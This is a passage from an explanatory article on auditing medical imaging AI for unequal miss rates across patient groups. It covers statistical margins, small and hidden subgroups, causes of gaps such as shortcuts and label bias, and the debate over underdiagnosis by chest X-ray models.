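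In the first row the observed miss rates are identical, but the true gap could still be 9 points. In the last row the difference is real but too small to matter under the plan. If both true miss rates are 20%, an audit needs about 1,100 sick people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference, which researchers should specify and justify beforehand. They can't derive it from statistics, and if they choose a wide margin, almost any system will pass.

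Pulse oximeters offer a regulatory precedent for setting a margin between groups. They estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin pigment can affect their accuracy. FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) covers how manufacturers should test for this. Medical Brief reports that the proposed limits on the difference between people with light and dark skin are under 3.5% when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and under 1.5% when it is higher. But in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 18 of 34 devices could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included, so testing against a margin also requires a large enough sample.

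Breast screening studies often use a related one-sided method, the non-inferiority test, to compare AI with human readers within each group, as Kelly and colleagues did. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between groups, because AI can do as well as radiologists in every group while both miss a larger share of cancers in one of them.

### Intersecting groups

Auditing combined groups, such as older Hispanic women, can leave too few sick people in each group to measure its miss rate precisely. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 sick people in a programme are Hispanic, half of those are women, and a quarter of those women are over 70. That leaves 12 or 13 people. If the software misses 5 of 12, the miss rate is 42%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 68%.

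Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the smallest disparity that a test could detect for each group size. Suppose the overall miss rate is 20% and a group has three sick people. If the group's true miss rate is also 20%, the chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. After correction for 20 comparisons, that chance would have to be below 0.25% for the result to be significant, so the software could miss every sick person in the group without failing the test.

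*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) built the same 0.15 gap into simulated groups of different sizes. The audit method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. Larger datasets don't always solve the problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to look for subgroups in which two models differed in how well they ranked patients. Of 158 subgroups chosen in advance, nine had a distinguishable difference, but only one of those, heart patients as a whole, had adequate statistical power. Heart patients aged 80 and over scored highest on the study's vulnerability index, but the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

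Small groups also need different methods. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in very small samples. For example, in *From voice biomarkers to telemedicine screening*, software detected all four cases of laryngeal cancer. Every bootstrap sample of those four cases gives a sensitivity of 100%, which suggests no uncertainty. The researchers' exact interval runs from 40% to 100%.

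Bayesian methods combine a small group's results with information from everyone else. If the auditor gives the overall miss rate of 20% the weight of 20 extra people, the estimate for the older Hispanic women becomes (5 + 4) / (12 + 20), or 28%. These estimates vary less than the raw rates, but they also make the miss rate look closer to average in a group that the software is failing. The auditor should therefore report the raw counts as well.

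Merging groups creates a similar problem. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) tested Black, Asian and mixed or other ethnicity as a single "non-White" group, which could hide a problem affecting only one of them. When a group is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating it as unresolved and collecting more data or looking at other evidence, such as which features the software uses and how it reaches its decisions.

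### Searching for groups nobody named

The groups for which the software performs worst may not match any category in the records. Automated methods search for these groups by sorting images into clusters and measuring the software's performance in each.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for hidden subgroup disparities in a model that detects an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They clustered the images into 15 groups using both the model's scores and visual features extracted by a separate general-purpose image model. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race, age and type of X-ray view.

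A search like this will always find a group that looks bad. If an auditor forms 1,000 random groups of 25 sick people each, and the true miss rate is 20% in all of them, the AI will probably appear to miss nearly half the cases in the worst group. Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by defining the groups on one set of images and measuring performance on a separate set of 22,281. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, after which 7 of the 15 groups still differed significantly in sensitivity from the remaining images.

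In a separate check, they added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a set of bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images with the disease. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the marks. The search was given no information about the marks but recovered all four combinations: neither mark, either one alone, and both.

The range of 0.10 to 0.98 still overstates how differently the model treats different types of patients. The clusters depend partly on the model's scores, so images with high scores tend to be grouped together, which almost guarantees high sensitivity in those groups. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02, so the model labeled nearly every image in it positive. The tests also counted images instead of patients, which probably makes some differences look more certain than they are.

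The type of X-ray view explained the groups better than demographics did, and nothing in the records explained some of the groups. When the researchers switched to an image model trained on biomedical data, the gaps were about as large, but the groups were different and more of them were linked to lung disease. An auditor should therefore treat a discovered group as a finding to investigate, and test it again by patient at another hospital. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that in the meantime a specialist should review images from any group with a high error rate, even if nobody knows what its members have in common.

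## How one group comes to be missed more often

An auditor who confirms a gap in miss rates still has to find its cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. The auditor can start by examining the scores. Software can miss more of a group's cases because it gives everyone in the group low scores, or because it is worse at telling the group's sick members from its healthy ones.

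### The same gap from two different faults

Suppose a screening programme counts a score of 1 or more as a positive result. In three hypothetical groups, healthy people's scores and sick people's scores each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and only the averages differ.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the healthy | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
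| Average score of the sick | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| **Miss rate** | **16%** | **31%** | **31%** |
| False positive rate | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate if a threshold of 0.5 cuts the miss rate to 16% | – | 16% | 31% |

In group A, the threshold is one standard deviation below the average score of sick patients, so on a bell curve 84% of them score above it. In groups B and C, it is only half a standard deviation below the average, so 69% do. The AUROC depends on the distance between the average sick and healthy scores. Dividing that distance by √2 gives 1.41 for groups A and B and 1.06 for group C. The AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve below that value, which is 0.92 for groups A and B and 0.86 for group C.

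The software ranks group B's members as accurately as group A's but scores them all half a point lower. Lowering group B's threshold by half a point therefore gives it exactly group A's error rates. The software ranks group C's members less accurately because the sick ones look more like the healthy ones. Lowering group C's threshold by the same amount nearly doubles its false alarms. If the group has 100 sick and 9,900 healthy members, the change finds 15 more cases but adds about 1,480 false alarms.

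When a group's miss rate is high, an unusually low false positive rate suggests a threshold problem, while an ordinary one suggests a ranking problem. Many real gaps will be a mixture of both.

### Too few training examples

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the training images. If 95% of the images come from group A and the rest from group B, a change that cuts group A's error rate by 1 percentage point and raises group B's by 15 still lowers the average by 0.2 points, so training favours that change.

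Petersen and colleagues divide a model's expected error in a group into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Statistical bias is how far the model's average prediction over many possible training sets is from the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. Irreducible error remains even with a perfect model and unlimited data, because the image doesn't contain enough information. A shortage of examples can increase bias and variance but not irreducible error.

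The effect of training a model on more data from one group varies a good deal in practice. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study in which models did better for each sex when more of the training images came from that sex. But for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models still did worse in women than in men even when every training image came from a woman. When Petersen and colleagues trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, raising the share of women in the training data slightly improved the results for both sexes.

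Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the effect of the training mix by keeping the number of images fixed and raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate in older patients whether or not this training included any of them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when this training included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on that group reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

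Alloula and colleagues argue that a group's share of the training data matters when the model's internal representation already separates that group from the others. If the model represents two groups similarly, it learns about both from examples of either. They prove a version of this for models with only the last layer retrained, and their experiments show a correlation in more general cases.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, also found no statistically significant link between changes in a group's share of the data and changes in performance for that group. By contrast, *FairGen* (2026) reports narrower gaps after researchers added computer-generated images to the training data, mainly because performance improved for the groups where it had been weaker. In one comparison, the score for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

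These results show that a vendor who blames a gap in miss rates on under-representation needs more evidence than the group's share of the training set. Most of the results concern accuracy or ranking, so they don't give the size of any such gap.

### Disease that looks different or arrives at another stage

Some forms of a disease are harder to detect, and these forms may be more common in one group. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists 23 cancers that either the software alone found or the software missed. Four lacked both the oestrogen receptor and HER2, two of the three markers missing from triple-negative tumours. The software missed three of these four but only two of the other 19. Triple-negative tumours are more common in Black women than in White women, so Black women would be affected more if the software were worse at detecting them. Four cases are too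 few to show that it is, and the list leaves out the cancers that both the software and the radiologists found.

Software can look better in a group that is worse off because that group's tumours are found at a later stage. If members of a group attend screening less often, their tumours have longer to grow and are easier to see. In the earlier example, the software missed 35% of small tumours and 5% of large ones, which gave a miss rate of 14% in a group where 30% of tumours were small. If late attendance reduced the share of small tumours to 20%, the miss rate would be 11%, even though patients in that group were diagnosed later.

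### Tissue that hides the disease

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. The size of the effect is visible in counts from Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion*. They examined 68,478 mammograms that radiologists had read at a Philadelphia hospital, and counted a cancer as missed if the diagnosis came within a year of a normal result. Adding their figures for Black and White women gives these miss rates:

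| Breast density | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fatty | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered dense tissue | 256 | 17 | 6% |
| Heterogeneously dense | 100 | 28 | 22% |
| Extremely dense | 5 | 7 | 58% |

The miss rate was about 17% for White women and 7% for Black women, who had less dense breasts on average. If the White women with cancer had had the same mix of breast densities as the Black women with cancer, their miss rate would have been about 12%. Density therefore accounts for roughly half the gap, though this estimate is uncertain because only 52 cancers were missed in all. Mahmoud and colleagues note that other recent research found the highest false negative rates in Black women. Uneven follow-up could also have affected the comparison.

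These were radiologists' misses, but software reads the same images. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews one study in which software missed seven of 68 cancers, and six of the seven were in dense breasts. Petersen and colleagues give a similar example from abdominal ultrasound, which produces poorer images in patients with obesity.

Unusual anatomy doesn't always lead to more misses. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, sensitivity stayed between 90% and 92% in women with earlier breast surgery or a marker clip left by a biopsy, but their false positive rate was about twice that of other women. The software marked the right place in 80% to 81% of these women's cancers, compared with 87% in other women, though this difference could be due to chance. A cancer can count as found even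 if the software flagged the wrong spot, so an audit should check the location too.

### Machines and settings

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) measured how seven features of the imaging process, such as the machine version, X-ray exposure and compression force, affected AI and human readers. The researchers ran 11 leading models from a public competition, and a combination of them, on 28,278 screening mammograms from 22,626 women, of which 324 mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. After the researchers adjusted for several clinical factors, these features were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity.

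Different image properties affected the software and the radiologists. Each one-standard-deviation increase in X-ray exposure lowered the combined model's specificity by 4.5 points but had no clear effect on the radiologists. Stronger compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points but had no clear effect on the model. A radiologist who finds an image readable therefore can't assume that the software will read it well.

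The study doesn't compare demographic groups, but a gap could arise if one group is screened more often on older machines. Suppose an older machine lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points for everyone, and 70% of group B's patients have their mammograms on it, compared with 20% of group A's. Group B's miss rate would then be 5 points higher. Breast thickness was also one of the seven features, so part of the apparent effect of the equipment may come from the patient's body.

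Comparisons of individual manufacturers usually involve few cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, sensitivity on Siemens machines was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers alone. That subgroup had only 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two cancers.

### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanied the disease in the training images but isn't a sign of it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer model that learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images with those marks. In another example, the training photographs came from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic used a different imaging system and often placed a ruler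 beside the lesion, so a model could learn to treat the ruler and the image quality as signs of cancer. A patient photographed with a phone and no ruler would get a lower score.

Shortcuts can cause either kind of fault. If all of group B's photographs come from a camera that the model associates with harmless lesions, the whole group scores low, which is a threshold problem. If the model associates rulers with cancer, and clinicians put them beside group A's tumours but not group B's, only group B's sick members get lower scores, which is a ranking problem.

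A model can also learn to detect which group a patient belongs to. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that models can recognise a patient's race from medical images. More recent work has found strong traces of patients' sex in the internal representations of chest X-ray models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding such traces, combines several detection methods because a single method can give misleading results. In simulated data with no shortcut, three of 12 methods wrongly reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but would have missed the weakest simulated shortcut, which only five methods detected.

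A model that can recognise a patient's group doesn't necessarily use that information, but one that does can miss more cases. Suppose the disease is half as common in group B, and group B's images are as informative as group A's in the first example. A model that didn't use group membership would miss 16% of cases in both groups. A model that recognised group B and had learned its lower prevalence would halve its estimate of each member's odds of disease. An image would then have to raise the odds twice as much to be called positive. This moves the cutoff from a reading of 1 to 1.35, because the odds are proportional to e^(2x) for a reading of x, and e^(2 × 0.35) is about 2. Group B's miss rate rises from 16% to 26%, and its false positive rate falls from 16% to 9%.

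If the disease really is half as common, these risk estimates are correct, and Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept this kind of gap. If it only looks rarer because doctors have underdiagnosed it, label bias has made the estimates too low.

### Losses before and after the software

A miss rate covers only the sick people who were screened. The chance that a screening programme finds someone's disease also depends on whether that person is eligible, attends, and completes the follow-up. In this invented example, the software works equally well in both groups:

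| Share of sick people who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| are eligible | 90% | 80% |
| attend, if eligible | 80% | 65% |
| test positive, if they attend | 85% | 85% |
| complete follow-up, if they test positive | 95% | 85% |
| **get a diagnosis through screening** | **58%** | **38%** |

The last row is the product of the other four. An audit of the software alone would find the same 15% miss rate in each group.

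Under Pennsylvania's rules for extra breast screening, Black women can qualify less often than White women. A 2023 state law requires insurers to cover additional scans, such as MRI, for women at higher risk of breast cancer. Mahmoud and colleagues applied two of its criteria to past patients: extremely dense breasts, or heterogeneously dense breasts combined with a lifetime cancer risk above 20%. Among women with a recorded risk score, 8.4% of White women and 1.6% of Black women qualified. Among women whose cancers had been missed, who had the most to gain from another scan, the criteria covered 10 of the 35 White women (29%) and none of the 17 Black women.

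These counts are small, and the confidence interval for Black women runs from 0% to 20%. One of the study's tables also gives 11 covered White women instead of 10. The law covers women with a family history of breast cancer, a criterion the study did not apply separately, so more of the 52 women might have qualified. The study shows that extra screening under these criteria would have reached some of the White women with missed cancers and none of the Black women. It doesn't show that the rules caused a higher miss rate, since missed cancers were rarer among Black women at this hospital.

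The risk score explains much of the difference. It put 6.4% of White women but 0.7% of Black women above the 20% line, and the researchers treated women with no score as low risk. Dropping the score and offering extra scans to everyone with dense breasts would have covered 26 of the 35 White women and 9 of the 17 Black women. But it would have required scanning 40% of the White women and 20% of the Black women who had normal mammograms, or several hundred women for each missed cancer.

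### Checking the training data for shortcuts

An auditor can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables. For each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, G-AUDIT calculates two numbers:

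- **Utility** is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Formally, it is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where Y is the diagnosis, A is the attribute and H measures uncertainty, with a correction for chance.
- **Detectability** is how well a separate model can infer the attribute from the image. Where the disease itself affects the image, the tool trains this model separately on sick and healthy patients, so that it can't infer the attribute from signs of the disease.

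An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high, since a model has to be able to see a cue and gain something from using it. Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
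| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The original size remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible loss in performance, they added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to cancer about as strongly as the real attributes were, and then reversed the link in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was fully visible and real attributes may not be.

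G-AUDIT doesn't measure miss rates, and low utility doesn't guarantee that they are equal. Skin colour was almost useless for predicting whether a lesion in this collection was malignant, so a model was unlikely to use it as a shortcut. A model trained on the collection could still miss more cancers on dark skin, for instance because it was trained on too few of them. The tool also covers only recorded attributes, and an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring one is a shortcut or a genuine risk factor.

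### Telling the causes apart

The checks below start with those that need only existing results and end with those that need the vendor's help.

1. Make sure the gap is real. Check the diagnoses, the follow-up and the number of cases in each group, because every later step relies on them.
2. Plot the scores of sick and healthy people separately for each group. If both curves are lower in one group, look for a cause that affects everyone in it, such as a camera or a learned difference in prevalence. If only the sick score lower, look for disease that is harder to see, poorer images or too few training examples.
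3. Compare cases of the same type, size and tissue density. If the gap disappears, the mix of disease or anatomy explains it.
4. Compare patients scanned on the same machine with the same settings, within each hospital. If the gap disappears only then, investigate the equipment and how each hospital uses it.
5. Test suspected shortcuts by changing the image. Cover the ruler or hospital tag, or add one where there was none, and run the software again. A large change in the score shows that the software uses the cue.
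6. Ask the vendor to retrain the model with increasing numbers of images from the affected group. If the miss rate falls at the same false positive rate, more examples are likely to help. If it stays flat, the model may be too simple, the labels may be poor, or the images may not contain enough information.
7. Count the people lost at each stage outside the software, from eligibility to completed follow-up. Do this even if the earlier checks have explained the gap.

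Several causes can be present at once, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others. The retraining check is also easy to misread, because a lack of improvement can look like proof that a disease is harder to detect in one group. Petersen and colleagues cite a dermatology study in which retraining on additional images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the gap between skin tones. An auditor should therefore check the quality of the added images as well as their number before concluding that more training can't help.

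## Chest X-ray models and the dispute over underdiagnosis

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that software that reads chest X-rays wrongly clears sick patients more often if they belong to groups that have historically received poorer care. Later studies have mostly found a similar gap, but researchers disagree on how much of it comes from the model, the labels, the mix of patients or the threshold.

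### The 2021 finding

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a network on each of three public collections of X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a fourth network on all 707,626 images combined. Most of the labels name an abnormality, such as fluid around the lungs. One label, "no finding", means the radiologist's report recorded none of the listed abnormalities.

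The study measures underdiagnosis as the false positive rate of "no finding". A positive call on this label is an all-clear, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the software calls healthy. The rate is therefore a miss rate:

P(software predicts "no finding" | at least one abnormality recorded)

In the same way, the label's false negative rate is the share of normal images that the software calls abnormal, which is the usual false alarm rate. An auditor who assumes the ordinary meanings will read the results backwards. The measure is also lenient, because a patient with both a tumour and fluid around the lungs counts as found even if the software reacted only to the fluid.

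With one threshold for everyone, the Boston model had higher miss rates for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher miss rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports miss rates for the same type of network trained on Boston images. The network classified as normal 25% of the abnormal images from Black patients, 19% of those from white patients and 17% of those from Asian patients. The difference between women (21%) and men (19%) was much smaller.

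In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest miss rates instead. Only about 1% of its images, roughly 60 in the test set, came from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with an illness it is studying, and its "no finding" label rules out fewer diseases. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the other results, but it shows that the pattern depends on the hospital and the labels.

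Groups with higher miss rates generally had lower false alarm rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a model that read a group's images badly would make more errors of both kinds, so the software must be selectively labeling these patients healthy. They suspected that doctors had underdiagnosed the same groups, and that the software had learned this from the labels and made it worse. The pattern is evidence that the model is not merely noisy. But it also appears whenever one group's scores run lower than another's at a shared threshold, as in the earlier example of two groups with the same AUROC. Biased diagnoses can lower a group's scores, but so can other factors.

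### Objections to the labels and the comparison

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that the study could not separate three kinds of difference between groups. Groups can differ in size and in traits such as age (population shift), in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), or in how the same appearance on an X-ray is labeled (annotation shift), as would happen if doctors underdiagnosed one group. A developer can correct for the first two by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, because the link between image and disease still holds. The most effective remedy for annotation shift, and perhaps the only one, is to relabel the images.

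The first two kinds of difference were present. In the Stanford collection, 7% of images from White women over 40 and 9% of those from Black women over 40 had the "no finding" label. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for White women and 21% for Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in such data even if the model had learned nothing improper.

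They also objected to the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes could then appear to treat the groups equally, while a fair model could appear to treat them unequally.

Suppose a fair model flags 80% of abnormal images and 20% of normal ones in every group. In one group of 1,000 patients, 300 are sick, but doctors have recorded 60 of them as healthy. The model flags 48 of those 60, along with 140 of the 700 healthy patients. The audit counts all 188 as false alarms among the 760 patients recorded as healthy, a rate of about 25% instead of 20%. The recorded miss rate stays at 20%.

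The fair model in this example appears to raise more false alarms in the underdiagnosed group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed diagnoses. The objection is a good reason to distrust the measured rates, but it doesn't by itself explain the pattern they found.

Random labelling errors can explain part of the direction. When researchers compared Stanford's automatic labels with radiologists' own readings, "no finding" had an F1 score (a kind of average of PPV and sensitivity) of only 0.76. Suppose the labelling software fails to record 24% of normal images as normal, in every group alike, and makes no other errors. Suppose also that the X-ray model misses 10% of abnormal images and clears 80% of normal ones in every group. In the Boston collection, 29% of images from White patients and 38% of those from Black patients have the "no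 finding" label. Taking those as the true shares of normal images gives:

| Per 1,000 images | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Truly abnormal | 710 | 620 |
| Abnormal and missed | 71 | 62 |
| Normal but recorded as abnormal | 70 | 91 |
| Of these, cleared by the model and counted as misses | 56 | 73 |
| **Recorded miss rate** | **16%** | **19%** |

The true miss rate is 10% in both groups, but the recorded rates differ by about 3 percentage points because the group with more normal images has more false "misses". That is about half the gap Glocker and colleagues measured between Black and White patients. The error rates are assumed, so the example shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

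Labelling errors may also be more common in some groups. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four labelling tools against three radiologists. The best tools were 92% to 94% accurate overall, but accuracy varied with the patient's age.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the problem of confounding in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. Race is correlated with age and sex in these datasets. Black patients are on average two to five years younger than White and Asian patients in the Boston data that Glocker and colleagues used, and five to eight years younger in the Stanford data. Women account for 60% of the Boston images from Black patients and 43% of those from White patients. Since younger patients and women also had higher miss rates, differences in age and sex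 could explain some of the racial gap.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis* that they agreed with several points about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labelling, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the software. That position is compatible with most of the criticism, but the 2021 study had not established the cause of the gap.

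### The same ranking at different operating points

Glocker and colleagues tried to separate the causes by changing the test set. They resampled the images so that the racial groups were equal in number and similar in age and disease prevalence, then measured the same models again. These are the miss rates before and after:

| Finding and hospital | White | Asian | Black | White, resampled | Asian, resampled | Black, resampled |
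|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality, Boston | 19% | 17% | 25% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Any abnormality, Stanford | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, Boston | 16% | 16% | 21% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, Stanford | 23% | 22% | 29% | 22% | 20% | 28% |

For "any abnormality", resampling removed the gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston. A miss rate doesn't depend on how many healthy people a group contains, so matching prevalence can affect it only by changing which sick people are in the test. Fluid around the lungs appears in about 38% of the abnormal images from White patients in Boston but only 26% of those from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found it less often in wrongly cleared patients than in sick patients generally, which suggests it is relatively easy to detect. The mix of disease therefore probably accounts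 for some of the original gap, as the mix of tumour sizes did in the earlier breast cancer example.

The gap for fluid hardly changed, with Black patients' miss rate still 5 to 6 points higher than White patients' at both hospitals, so age and prevalence don't explain it. Black patients also had a lower false alarm rate (15% against 22% in Boston before resampling) and, in Boston, a slightly higher AUROC (0.91 against 0.89). The model ranked their images at least as well but classified fewer of them as positive.

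Glocker and colleagues also swapped the training data. A model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston cleared 25% of the abnormal images from Black patients and 19% of those from White patients, the same rates as the model trained in Boston. They took this as a sign that the gap comes from the composition of the test images and not from what the model learned. The swap rules out a quirk of one hospital's training data but not biased labels, because both collections used the same labelling software and doctors at both hospitals may have underdiagnosed the same groups of patients.

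The resampled figures are evidence about cause, but a hospital's patients are not a resampled population. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts have important clinical consequences even when the model ranks patients equally well within every group.

### Whether the software uses race

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found information about age, race and sex in the internal features of models trained to detect disease in chest, eye and skin images. The usual test is to freeze a trained disease model, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to predict race. If the new layer can do this, the features contain information about race.

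Glocker and colleagues argue that this test cannot show whether the disease model uses that information. Suppose a computer sorts objects by colour using the sum of two measurements, and the difference between those measurements gives the objects' shape. A new layer could be trained to predict shape perfectly from the same measurements, even though the computer doesn't use shape to sort by colour. A positive result is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

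In another, more informative experiment, they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time, which encourages it to learn features for race. In Boston, the miss rate for fluid around the lungs rose from 21% to 26% in Black patients and fell from 16% to 14% in White patients. False alarms moved the other way, falling from 15% to 11% in Black patients. The AUROC did not change in either group.

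This is expected if the network used race as a clue to prevalence, since 16% of the Boston images from Black patients show fluid, compared with 27% of those from White patients. At Stanford, where the two figures are closer (33% and 41%), the Black miss rate rose by only 2 points. The ordinary disease model had a milder version of the same pattern, so it may have used race in the same way, but less. The experiment shows that this mechanism is plausible but doesn't prove that it caused the original gap.

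### The angle of the X-ray

The way staff take the X-ray can also contribute to differences between the groups. In a posteroanterior view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior view, it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to leave the bed. A model can learn that anteroposterior images tend to come from sicker people and give those images higher scores.

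A different mix of standing and bedside X-rays could produce a gap between groups. In an invented example, software with a single threshold misses 30% of sick patients in standing views and 10% in bedside views, whatever their race. If standing views make up 30% of group A's abnormal images and 60% of group B's, the software misses 16% of sick patients in group A and 22% in group B. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the software misses the same share in both, would close the gap without requiring data on patients' race.

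*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way an X-ray is taken, including its view, affects how well AI can recognise race. Choosing a separate threshold for each view reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups. However, later work on 117 chest models found significant racial differences in false alarms in 102 of them, even when comparing patients within the same hospital and view.

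### Vision-language models compared with radiologists

Most of the models in this dispute learned from disease labels. A vision-language model instead learns from X-rays paired with the text of their reports. This avoids the errors of labelling software, but the reports still contain the doctors' own mistakes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on the Boston, Stanford and NIH collections, a Spanish collection (PadChest) and a Vietnamese collection (VinDr).

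CheXzero did about as well as three radiologists or better on 666 Stanford images, with AUROCs from 0.917 to 0.938 for the three main findings. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, with an especially large gap between White men and Black women.

Those results are much less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Black patients made up about 5% of the whole Stanford collection. At that rate, about 36 of the 666 images would come from Black patients and perhaps 15 from Black women, with fewer still showing any one disease. Yet the paper gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison involving White men and Black women. So few patients could not produce a p-value that small. It probably reflects the number of bootstrap draws (1,000), which can be increased without adding patients. Averaging the three radiologists' results also reduces their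 chance variation, which makes their gaps look smaller compared with a single model's.

The larger collections provide more evidence, particularly on age. In the Boston data, the rate at which CheXzero wrongly classified sick patients as healthy was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Black patients and women also had higher miss rates, and Black women had higher rates still.

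Yang and colleagues examined 48 radiographic findings in the Spanish data. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. Chance could account for many of the smaller gaps, because some findings appeared in little more than 100 images. The largest gap between men and women, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules and came from 102 images. A 95% interval for a difference based on so few images should be at least 30 points wide, but the paper's runs only from 22.5 to 26.0. The large age gaps are harder to attribute to chance, although few young patients will have had some of these findings.

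Learning without disease labels did not reliably reduce the gaps. On the Boston test images, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a label-trained network with almost the same AUROC. On the other four collections, CheXzero's gaps were generally larger.

Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero's knowledge of demographics contributes to the gaps. They trained a new last layer to predict race from the model's features. On 480 Boston images, it identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than chance. Because this test required training a new layer, Glocker and colleagues' objection applies here too.

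### 117 models in two hospitals

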